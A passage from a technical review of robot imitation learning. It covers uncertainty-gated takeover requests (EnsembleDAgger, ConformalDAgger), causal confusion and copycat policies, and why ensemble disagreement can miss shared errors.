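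This is close to a direct test of the error-disagreement identity. Changing the goal changes the right action in positions the policy has seen many times, but at the moment of the change, the inputs and the trained policies stay the same. The policy is doing exactly what the expert taught it, so it is not badly trained, but its actions are confident errors wherever the disagreement signal stays low.

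The EnsembleDAgger learner in this experiment has three members. It requests help when they disagree strongly and a safety classifier predicts a large gap between policy and expert. The classifier can't detect the new goal either, because it learned to predict the gap from earlier data. The competing method, ConformalDAgger, keeps an interval around the policy's action meant to contain the expert's action. The interval widens when the expert's labels fall outside it, and a wide interval triggers requests.

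In both cases the simulated expert also supplies an action unasked at 20 per cent of steps. Averaged over five random seeds, the results for episode 5 were as follows:

| | EnsembleDAgger | ConformalDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with expert intervention | about 30% | about 60%, up from about 20% |
| Peak miscoverage | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Miscoverage in later episodes | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Miscoverage is the share of steps at which the expert's action lies outside the learner's interval. For EnsembleDAgger, Zhao and colleagues used an interval of three standard deviations, so a peak of 1.0 means that every expert action fell outside it. EnsembleDAgger's gate doesn't use this interval, so miscoverage measures how misleading the ensemble's agreement was, not how many requests were missed.

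The intervention rates include the unrequested labels, so they understate how much more often ConformalDAgger requested help than EnsembleDAgger. If those labels arrive independently of the requests, EnsembleDAgger's total of 30 per cent means that it requested help at about one step in eight, while ConformalDAgger's total of 60 per cent means that it did so at about half of all steps.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ordinary covariate shift without a change of goal. They moved only the robot's starting position, which put the policy in unfamiliar states, and EnsembleDAgger and ConformalDAgger performed about equally well. When nothing changed, every method made few requests. Disagreement was therefore a reasonable signal for new inputs but failed when familiar inputs required new actions.

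A version of the experiment with a nut-assembly task shows that this can happen without the expert changing his or her mind. The robot has to thread a ring onto a peg, and Zhao and colleagues moved the peg after training. They class this as a change in the environment, but the policy's input contains the robot's joint angles and the ring's position, not the peg's. The policy therefore can't distinguish a moved peg from an expert who has started putting rings somewhere else. ConformalDAgger made more requests than the other methods and ended with a higher success rate. It also did so when the peg stayed where it was, because the policy was still poor after its 30 demonstrations.

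### How much depended on the thresholds

Zhao and colleagues were testing their own method, ConformalDAgger, and they also chose the thresholds for the methods they compared it with. They aimed for thresholds at which each method requested help only occasionally before the goal changed, which for EnsembleDAgger meant a disagreement threshold of 0.06. At 0.03, EnsembleDAgger coped with the new goal, but it had also requested help at 70 to 80 per cent of steps in the first episode, before the goal changed. A learner that requests help this often will be shown the new goal whether or not its disagreement signal responds to the change. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger missed the change and went on making wrong predictions. ConformalDAgger was less sensitive to its threshold and worked at values from 0.03 to 0.15.

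The 30 per cent figure therefore reflects both a limit on interruptions and a property of ensembles. Most people who deploy a gated robot will want such a limit.

LazyDAgger, another comparison method, made even more requests than ConformalDAgger after the change, probably because its rule for handing back control takes the expert's actual action into account. A single takeover, whatever triggers it, is enough to expose the new goal and keep the expert in charge.

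ConformalDAgger's advantage also depended on expert labels being scarce. When the expert supplied an unrequested action at 90 per cent of steps, all the methods adapted quickly.

### The whiteboard robot

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm that wipes a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. A person gave 50 demonstrations by remote control, always wiping in a straight line, and later switched to a zigzag. The policy works from two camera images, and neither shows which style the person now prefers.

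With the zigzag expert, ConformalDAgger's requests added up to about 35 time steps of human control, far more than with the straight-line expert. Requests from EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger rose only slightly. The retrained ConformalDAgger policy produced a more distinct zigzag than the other two, though this is a visual judgement of the paths.

This comparison is a weaker test of ensembles than the simulation because Zhao and colleagues drew three samples from a single diffusion policy instead of training separate policies. A diffusion policy generates actions at random from the range it learned in the demonstrations, so the spread of its samples mostly shows how much the demonstrations varied. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why the signal stayed low at the board, where all the demonstrations had followed nearly the same path.

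### Intermittent quantile tracking

The interval in ConformalDAgger comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that put a range around a model's output and adjust its width so that it contains the true answer a chosen share of the time. The usual online version requires the true answer after every prediction. Zhao and colleagues adapted it for an expert who answers only sometimes and called the result intermittent quantile tracking.

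In one dimension, with a single half-width q, the interval runs from a − q to a + q, where a is the policy's action. After each step, the half-width changes as follows:

q_new = q + (γ/p) × (err − α) × obs

- obs is 1 if the expert supplied an action at this step, and 0 otherwise.
- err is 1 if the expert's action lies outside the interval, and 0 otherwise.
- α is the target miscoverage, such as 0.1.
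- γ is a step size.
- p is the probability that the expert supplies an action at this step, whether asked or unasked.

When no label arrives, obs is 0 and q does not change. Dividing by p makes up for the missing labels. If the expert answers at one step in five, each answer counts five times, so the average change in q is the same as if the expert had answered every time. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies this as inverse probability weighting, a standard statistical technique for missing data.

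In the example where the three policies steer about 0.30 and the expert would steer −0.20, the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40. Suppose q starts at 0.1, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and p = 0.2, and the gate opens when q exceeds 0.4. If the expert happens to supply an action of −0.20 unasked, the action falls outside the interval, so q rises by (0.1/0.2) × 0.9 = 0.45, from 0.1 to 0.55, and the gate opens.

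The expert now answers at every step, so p is 1. Each action inside the interval lowers q by 0.01, and each action outside raises it by 0.09. As long as the policy's error stays at 0.5, q stays around 0.5 and the gate remains open. The variance of the three outputs does not change.

However, the width of the interval does not depend on the current input, so the method handles an isolated error less well than a change of goal, which makes the policy wrong at almost every step. If the car goes wrong at only one junction in every hundred steps, a label there will open the gate just after the junction. Sixteen correct steps later, q is back below 0.4, so the interval is narrow again by the next such junction and the car makes the same wrong turn without a request. This still meets the target, because an error at 1 per cent of steps is well within a miscoverage of 10 per cent.

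### Why it needs labels that the learner did not request

For intermittent quantile tracking, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the actual miscoverage over T steps and the target α. With a constant step size, the bound simplifies to

gap ≤ (B/γ + 1/p_min) / T

where B is the largest possible distance between the two actions and p_min is the lowest probability of a label at any step. The gap shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the sequence of situations.

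Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, describe this as a guarantee about expected coverage, averaged over which labels arrive. It has to be an average because a very unlucky run could have no labels, in which case q would never move and every interval could miss.

Unrequested labels are needed because the bound contains the term 1/p_min. If labels arrive only on request and the gate has a fixed threshold, as on the whiteboard robot, the probability of a label is zero while q is below the threshold. Without a label, q doesn't change, so the gate stays closed permanently and the bound becomes infinite. An expert who sometimes provides labels unasked keeps p_min above zero.

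In the steering example, B is 2 because steering runs from −1 to 1. With p_min = 0.2, the bound is 25/T, which falls to 0.01 after 2,500 steps. The simulated robot's gate is slightly random, so it makes a request with a probability of about 0.25 per cent even when the interval has zero width. If these requests were the only source of labels, the bound would be 420/T and would take 42,000 steps to reach 0.01.

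Each episode in the simulation has at most 200 steps, and q resets to its starting value when an episode begins. Over 200 steps, the steering example's bound allows a miscoverage of up to 0.225 when the target is 0.1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and they rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful.

The unrequested labels were also more regular than a human supervisor's would be. In the simulation they arrived at random with a fixed probability p, and the whiteboard robot's interface imitated this by prompting the person at 20 per cent of steps. A real supervisor who is busy with other robots might supply no labels for long periods, and the learner would have to estimate p. If the estimate is too high, each label gets too little weight.

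*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder case in which a learner sees the right answer only when it queries. The algorithm queries at random, at a rate of T^(−1/3) over T steps, which is 10 per cent for a thousand steps and 1 per cent for a million. With six candidate interval widths, the expected coverage over a million steps is guaranteed to be within 0.04 of a chosen level. The paper also proves that choosing when to query based on the current input or past results cannot improve the guarantee in the worst case. An uncertainty signal may save queries in practice, but the guarantee comes from random queries that ignore the signal.

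Their result assumes that the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance. That assumption is doubtful for a robot, because each action affects what the robot sees next.

### Comparisons that leave out missed requests

Other studies compare EnsembleDAgger with newer gates without showing how often it failed to request a takeover when it was wrong. Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed about half the time and ran 100 episodes per task. Their method predicted failures with an F1 score 42.7 per cent higher than EnsembleDAgger's. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, so EnsembleDAgger's lower score could come from missed failures, false alarms or both.

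*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports the share of each run that a human spent intervening. The paper's method, UPS, uses a vision-language model to judge the predicted outcomes of several possible actions, and requests a takeover only when none fits the instruction.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | Human decides when to intervene | UPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
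| Inserting a block | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Simulated nut and peg | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.058 |

EnsembleDAgger took up more human time than letting a person step in at any moment, which suggests that it made needless requests. It could still have missed necessary ones. In the block task, the human was in control for 6 per cent of a run when free to step in and for 26 per cent under EnsembleDAgger, but these rates don't show whether the human took over at the same points in both cases.

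Yuan and colleagues report silent failures and needless requests separately for the vision-language model, but leave those entries blank for EnsembleDAgger. In the cup task with ambiguous instructions, an uncalibrated version of the model chose an action that failed in 8 of 20 trials. Calibrating the model and letting it ask the user clarifying questions reduced this to 2. Retraining on human corrections then raised the success rate from 65 to 80 per cent, but silent failures also rose to 4 of 20, accounting for all the remaining failures. The robot correctly requested help in 5 trials before retraining and in none afterwards.

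## Causal confusion: policies that learn the wrong cue

When Zhao and colleagues changed the goal, the policy went wrong because its input did not contain what the expert was responding to. A policy can also go wrong when its input contains an extra cue that predicts the expert's action about as well as the true cause does, because the policy may learn to rely on that cue instead.

### The brake light

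The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the expert's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

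A hypothetical example shows why training allows this. Suppose the recordings contain 100,000 frames and 100 stops for pedestrians, each with 30 frames of braking, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first braking frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and on the first frame after braking ends, when the light is still on. It therefore makes 200 errors, or 0.2 per cent of all frames. A rule based on pedestrians could get every frame right, but a pedestrian is harder to recognise in an image than a lit lamp, and switching to the better rule would raise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

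The same rule is useless once the policy drives. The policy never brakes, because it brakes only in response to a light that comes on only when it brakes.

Past actions create shortcuts like this in many control tasks. Experts tend to keep doing what they were just doing, so the previous action predicts the next one. The input also contains traces of the previous action, such as a speed reading or the difference between two camera frames. Repeating that action was usually appropriate in the recordings, where the expert had chosen it, but in deployment the policy chooses it, so a policy that follows this cue repeats whatever mistake it has just made.

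### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave one set of policies the previous action as an extra input, which was a number added to the state variables in MountainCar and Hopper and a symbol drawn on the screen in the games. The comparison policies had the same network and demonstrations, but saw random noise in place of the extra number, or the game screen without the symbol.

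Both sets of policies predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. The comparison policies' rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower validation loss (its error on expert data kept out of training) but earned less reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

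Simple statistics on the demonstrations don't reveal the shortcut either. For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's action. The shortcut, the previous action, scored 0.654 bits, which was higher than one of the two real causes (0.377 and 0.707 bits). When they took the preceding state and action into account, all three scores fell below 0.03 bits, which would wrongly suggest that none of the inputs was a cause.

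### Driving with and without a record of the past

For evidence from more realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million frames of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each policy received the view from the car and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the overhead picture also showed where the car had recently been.

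| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, so lower values mean better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history scored 0.834, which corresponds to a typical probability of 43 per cent, and the policy without it scored 0.989, which corresponds to 37 per cent. The policy with history therefore predicted the expert's actions better, yet it drove only about half as far between interventions. The pattern was the same when the overhead picture always had north at the top. History lowered the perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 but cut the distance between interventions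 from 235.85 to 96.70.

The game's AI intervened whenever the car had been stuck or stationary for 30 seconds, so these interventions were not takeover requests. De Haan and colleagues call the figures strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting instead, but their comparison doesn't show which feature of the history caused the policy's errors.

### Inertia and copying

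The inertia problem is a particularly common form of causal confusion in driving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) identified it in a simulator. A car waiting at a red light in one frame is almost always still waiting in the next. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input can learn from this that low speed means no throttle, so the car may not set off again once it has stopped.

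More training data made the problem worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the test runs that failed because the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last 8 seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours did best overall. The extra hours were mostly more of the same ordinary driving.

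To weaken the shortcut, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn to use visual cues such as free space ahead and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate on empty streets from 66 to 90 per cent. The gains were smaller in regular traffic (from 54 to 56 per cent) and dense traffic (from 13 to 24 per cent), and some cars still failed to set off. A gate that responds to stalled progress, such as Reward-DAgger's, might catch these cars, but it would have to distinguish them from cars rightly waiting at a red light.

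Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that many reported cases of causal confusion result from policies copying the previous action. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every step except one, but it never pulls away. They expect this copycat problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its recent observations.

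Wen and colleagues measured copying by training a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine, without any observations. On all six simulated robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert's actions and 0.0011 for the imitator's. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

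Their remedy trains the policy together with an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation. The policy learns a representation that reveals no more about the previous action than the current action does. In Hopper, one version of this remedy raised the average reward from 293 to 683, although its error on held-out expert data was about ten times that of the copycat policy (0.0095 against 0.0009). A risk signal based only on error in the expert's data would rate the copycat policy as safer.

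### When a confused policy stays silent

These studies measured how badly policies performed, not how often they failed to request a takeover. The policies had no gate, which might have caught some of their errors. A causally confused policy makes a confident error only if the gate's signal also stays low when the shortcut and the true cause point to different actions.

Take an ensemble with a variance gate. Let L be 1 if the brake light is on and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 if a pedestrian is in the way and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each member brakes with strength

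wL + (1 − w)P

where w is the weight that the member puts on the light. In nearly all of the recordings L and P are equal, so every member gives the right answer whatever its value of w. The weights start to matter when a pedestrian steps out while the light is off. Then L is 0, P is 1, and each member's output is 1 − w, while the expert would brake with strength 1.

| Weights on the light | Outputs | Variance | Gate with a threshold of 0.01 |
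|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.00007 | Stays closed |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.06 | Opens |

In the first row, the car hardly brakes and the learner doesn't request a takeover. In the second row, the ensemble members rely on the light to different degrees, so the learner requests one. Causal confusion therefore causes an error without a takeover request only if the members share the shortcut and give it nearly the same weight.

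The gate could still trigger in the next few frames. As the car drives on, the pedestrian fills more of the image while the light stays off. The recordings contain no such frames, because the expert would have been braking by then. A detector that compared whole images might now classify the input as out-of-distribution, but the variance responds only to features that affect the members' outputs. If none of the members gives any weight to the pedestrian, they process the frame like one of the roughly 97,000 recorded frames with the light off, and all predict no braking. Even if the members begin to disagree, the expert has less time left to stop the car.

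The first wrong step is even harder to detect by novelty because the situation is familiar. The recordings contain 100 frames in which a pedestrian has appeared and the light is still off, all correctly labeled, but the policy has failed to fit these few examples.

A SafeDAgger classifier might do better here, because the policy and the expert differ on these 100 frames. But the frames make up only 0.1 per cent of the data, and the classifier's input also includes the dashboard, so it could learn that an unlit brake light means safety. ThriftyDAgger's risk signal would need training data in which similar situations ended badly. If the training runs contain no collisions with pedestrians, its estimate of success can stay high until the first collision.

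### Querying where candidate causes disagree

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy also relies on disagreement, but between policies that use different inputs. If the input has n variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ candidate sets of causes. Their method works as follows:

1. It trains a single network on the demonstrations while randomly hiding some of the variables and telling the network which ones it has hidden. The network thereby learns a separate policy for every candidate set.
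2. It runs a mixture of these policies and records the states they reach.
3. For each state, it calculates how far the individual policies' action probabilities differ, on average, from those of the mixture.
4. It asks the expert to label the states with the largest differences.
5. It scores candidate sets by how well their policies match the expert's answers, and selects the best one.

If the brake light and the pedestrian are the only variables, there are four candidate sets. When a pedestrian steps out and the light is off, the policy that receives only the light as input drives on, while the policy that receives only the pedestrian brakes. Because the two disagree, the method queries the expert about this state, and the expert's answer is evidence against the light as the correct cue. Every member of an ordinary ensemble receives the light as input, so all of them may rely on it, whereas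 this method hides the light from some policies.

The number of candidate sets doubles with each added variable. MountainCar with the previous action has three variables and eight candidate sets. An encoder reduces a Pong screen to 30 variables, which gives about a billion sets. To avoid testing each one, the method assumes that every variable contributes separately to the score and estimates the contributions by linear regression.

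On MountainCar, 20 expert queries brought the reward to −140. De Haan and colleagues report that DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a reward comparable to that of a policy without the extra input, and tens of thousands on Hopper. With the same small number of queries, their method beat DAgger on both tasks but closed only part of the gap to the policies without the extra input.

Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because a policy's agreement with the expert is an imperfect predictor of its reward. A second version of the method, which runs the candidate policies and compares their total rewards, did help on these games. But it requires the learner to try out policies that may be wrong, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a road with pedestrians.

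The method also needs each variable to represent a separate feature of the situation. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables using a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. Wen and colleagues tested the method with 100 environment interactions on robots that had to infer their speed from successive positions. On Hopper, it earned a reward of 145, compared with 978 for DAgger with 100 queries. They think it failed because it could not separate the features in their more complex observations. The large reduction in queries may therefore depend on starting with a short list of meaningful variables.

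The method is also limited as a gate because it selects states for labelling after the policies have run and doesn't hand over control during a run. An engineer could use the same disagreement score to trigger takeover requests, but the candidate policies would also disagree wherever hiding a real cause changes the action, which could produce many needless requests.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

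Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal explanation. They agree that imitators learn to rely on their own previous actions, but regard this as ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions affect its later inputs.

De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even though neither causes the other. Spencer and colleagues reply that the policies in these experiments can observe all the relevant variables, so there is no hidden confounder. They argue that behavioural cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a policy class that contained the expert's policy. In the brake-light example, with enough frames where a pedestrian is present and the light is off, the shortcut would eventually make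 too many errors on the training data for the learner to keep it. On this view, the real problems are too little data and a model that cannot represent what the expert does.

They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Learner can represent the expert's policy | Expert visits every state the learner may reach | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Plenty of demonstrations |
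| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Repeated labels from the expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, behavioural cloning can add up to TCuε to the cost of a run. Here C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does, and T, u and ε mean much the same as in DAgger's bound. If the learner sits at green lights 50 times as often as the expert, C is at least 50. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to identify the states it visits too often, then giving the expert's few examples of those states more weight in training. If the estimated weights are accurate, this removes the factor C from the bound without any further expert queries. In the hard regime, C is infinite because the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so there are no expert examples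 of those states to reweight.

The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If the problem is causal, removing the misleading input should help, while more demonstrations of the same kind may not. If the problem is covariate shift with limited data, a flexible model and varied demonstrations should make the extra input harmless, and failures should cluster in states the expert rarely visits. The decisive test would be to switch the brake light on or off by hand and see whether the expert's braking changes.

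Spencer and colleagues' experiments favour their prediction, at least for simple benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar, close to the expert's −99.6, and adding the previous action as an input raised the score only to −105.4. On a simulated walking robot, the extra input lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. They conclude that these benchmarks fall into the easy regime and don't show the compounding errors seen in real driving, so the results are weak evidence about cars.

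They also point out that in Wen and colleagues' study, an improved network without the adversary often matched DAgger. On the running robot, it earned a reward of 1,260, and DAgger earned 1,270 with 1,000 queries. On Hopper, however, it earned only 473, compared with 1,120 for DAgger.

Codevilla and colleagues found that inertia failures rise with more data, which seems to support the causal view. Spencer and colleagues could reply that the extra hours did not cover the states that matter, because all the training data came from a single simulated town. Codevilla and colleagues themselves blame a lack of diversity. Both sides agree that expert labels in the states the learner visits would solve the problem. Spencer and colleagues also accept that imitation can fail even with unlimited data if a cause is hidden from the learner, as the new goal was in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

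A gate is more likely to catch these errors if they occur in unfamiliar states. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) links inertia to sparse data, because a driving policy that observes more variables, such as speed and previous commands, is more likely to meet combinations that are rare in training. Disagreement among ensemble members may reveal such combinations, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake that itself produces a familiar input. When a car wrongly stays stopped at a green light, the policy receives a speed of zero and a previous action of "no throttle", as in thousands of recorded frames, and only the colour of the light differs. If the ensemble members give that colour little weight, their disagreement stays low for as long as the car stands there.

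### Gaze and human corrections

More recent remedies use information from people to steer training towards the right cue. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where human experts looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. Their training loss penalises the network when its strongest internal activity is outside the part of the image where the expert was looking. The trained policy doesn't need gaze data.

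Gaze training improved scores over behavioural cloning by an average of 27.1 per cent on Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, and by 13.0 per cent on the unmarked games. In the driving simulator, it raised the driving score by about 8 per cent on both familiar and new routes. Its protection against the shortcut varies between games. In Qbert, adding the previous action to the screen cut the score of ordinary behavioural cloning by 58 per cent and that of the gaze-trained policy by 37 per cent. In DemonAttack, the losses were 64 and 61 per cent. Gaze training raised the score in that game but left the policy almost as vulnerable as before.

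Gaze also can't distinguish a useful object from a misleading history of that object. A driver waiting at a red light looks at the light, but the policy can still learn to repeat its previous action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method is not designed for this copycat problem.

Causal confusion can also arise while a robot learns from its operator's takeovers. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) freeze a large pretrained robot policy and train a small network to correct its actions. The operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the network learns to predict the difference between the operator's action and the base policy's.

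Guo and colleagues prove that if the small network takes the base policy's action as an input, learning the correction is mathematically equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. A small network with only a few takeovers to learn from is poorly equipped to do that. Suppose the base policy steers 0.30 and the operator steers −0.20, so the correction is −0.50. The network can produce −0.30 of that by copying its input with the sign reversed. It must then predict the remaining −0.20 from the camera images, and that is the operator's whole action.

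Their solution is to withhold the base policy's action and supply only the size of the movement it proposes. In a simulated task where a robot places a thermal pad, the success rates were as follows:

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 57.5% |
| With corrections, base action as an input | 40.0% |
| With corrections, base action withheld | 95.0% |

The corrections therefore made performance worse when the network's input included the action it was meant to correct. In many of the failed runs, the gripper hovered over the target and made small adjustments until time ran out. The test had few trials, but the difference of 55 percentage points is large.

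Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data would remove this shortcut. But their theorem establishes only an equivalence with cloning the operator, which does not imply that cloning must fail. With enough takeovers and a large enough network, cloning might work well. The poor result is therefore also compatible with Spencer and colleagues' explanation that limited data and a limited model cause the failure. Guo and colleagues do not settle what to call the problem, and describe the whole family of such problems as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. They note that each form has so far needed either its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of querying the expert online, as DAgger does.

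In their method, the operator watches the robot and decides when to step in, so the method does not depend on takeover requests. If the operator does not step in, training treats the robot's action as acceptable and reinforces the correction the small network just made. This is reasonable as long as someone is watching. If a disagreement gate decided when to call the operator, every confident error would enter the training data as an approved action.

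## Why the members of an ensemble can be wrong together

If the members of an ensemble rely on the same shortcut, they will agree on the same wrong action. The number of errors a variance gate misses therefore depends on how often separately trained networks make the same mistake. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can check the classifiers' answers against known labels. Disagreement between two classifiers usually means the share of inputs on which their answers differ.

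### Networks that disagree about as often as they are wrong

There is evidence that disagreement within an ensemble tracks error on inputs that resemble the training data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and compared how often the two disagreed on new images with how often each was wrong. If each network is wrong on a share ε of the images, their disagreement can range from 0 (they make identical errors) to 2ε (they never err on the same image). The measured disagreement was close to ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained on the same 10,000 images from different random starting weights were wrong 33.7 per cent of the time and disagreed 30.7 per cent of the time.

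Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. In their theorem, the ensemble contains every network the training procedure could produce, each with one vote. The ensemble is calibrated if answers that get a share q of the votes are right in a share q of cases.

In a hypothetical braking task with two possible answers, take all the images for which 90 per cent of the networks answer "brake". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability

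0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

If the ensemble is calibrated, braking is right for 90 per cent of these images. A randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.1 on those images and 0.9 on the rest, so the error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is again 0.18. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between the two rates can't exceed the calibration error.

Disagreement can miss errors even when the networks disagree as often as each one errs. With two possible answers, two networks disagree only when exactly one is wrong. If each is wrong on 18 per cent of the images and they disagree on 18 per cent, they must be wrong together on 9 per cent. Half of each network's errors therefore cause no disagreement, even with perfect calibration. Five networks would all answer "brake" on 59 per cent of the images, and in a tenth of those cases they would all be wrong. A much larger ensemble would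 show the 10 per cent of dissenting votes more reliably, but the gated learners in the experiments above had only three or five members.

The match can also fail when the test images differ from the training images. Jiang and colleagues used pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles, and trained networks on one style at a time. The last column below is calculated from the other two. If two networks each have error rate e and disagree at rate d, they give the same wrong answer on a share of images between e − d and e − d/2.

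| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Photos | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0–1% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 0–13% |
| Photos | Art | 33.2% | 26.5% | 7–20% |
| Photos | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 46–57% |
| Photos | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 47–59% |

Disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of styles, so a change of style does not always make disagreement a poor guide to error. But a gate that called the expert whenever two photo-trained networks disagreed would have missed about half of all the cartoons, because both networks gave the same wrong answer on them. Nobody could have detected this from the disagreement rate alone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration in a new setting requires labelled data, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

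### A simple feature that every network learns

Networks can make the same mistakes because standard training favours simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that separates white swans from bears. Colour is enough for nearly every picture, but not for those of polar bears. Shape works for every picture but is harder to learn.

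They built artificial datasets to test how strong this preference is. In one of them, a single threshold on the simplest cue separated the two classes, but the cue carried no information for half of the examples, so a network that used only this cue could be right 75 per cent of the time. Each of the other cues predicted the class perfectly, but through a more complicated pattern in which the classes alternated in seven bands.

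Every network learned the simple, unreliable cue and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks were no more accurate than one network, at 75 per cent. Too little data does not explain this preference. In a related experiment, the training set was large enough for networks to learn the complex cues perfectly when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one. When the simple cue was present and right 95 per cent of the time, the networks ignored the complex ones and reached only about 95 per cent accuracy.

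The result was different when all the cues were equally simple. Individual networks were again right about 75 per cent of the time, this time because they had overfitted a small training set. But their random starting weights led them to use different cues, and an ensemble of 5 networks improved accuracy by about 15 per cent and an ensemble of 10 by about 20 per cent. Shah and colleagues did not measure takeover requests, but members that use different cues will tend to disagree when those cues conflict.

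The brake-light example resembles the dataset with one simple cue, so adding more members would probably not help there.

### Familiar backgrounds and missed alarms

A shortcut can also make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background partly predicted the type of bird. The correlation r was the share of waterbirds shown on water, which equalled the share of landbirds shown on land. At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird, and at r = 0.9 it matches the type of bird in nine pictures out of ten.

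The test images were water and land scenes without birds, which the networks should have flagged as unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues computed a familiarity score from each network's outputs and set the threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary bird pictures passed as familiar. "Positive" here means "familiar", so their false positive rate is the share of birdless scenes that also passed, each of which would be a missed alarm for a gate.

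| Test images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and land scenes without birds | 59.89% | 74.22% | 74.39% |
| House numbers | 15.32% | 25.53% | 43.89% |

For the birdless scenes, almost all of the rise came between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. The size of the rise is uncertain because results varied by about 12 percentage points across four training runs. The high starting value is less doubtful, since the networks missed most of the birdless scenes even when the background had been useless in training. The correlation also weakened detection of house numbers, which contain neither birds nor landscapes.

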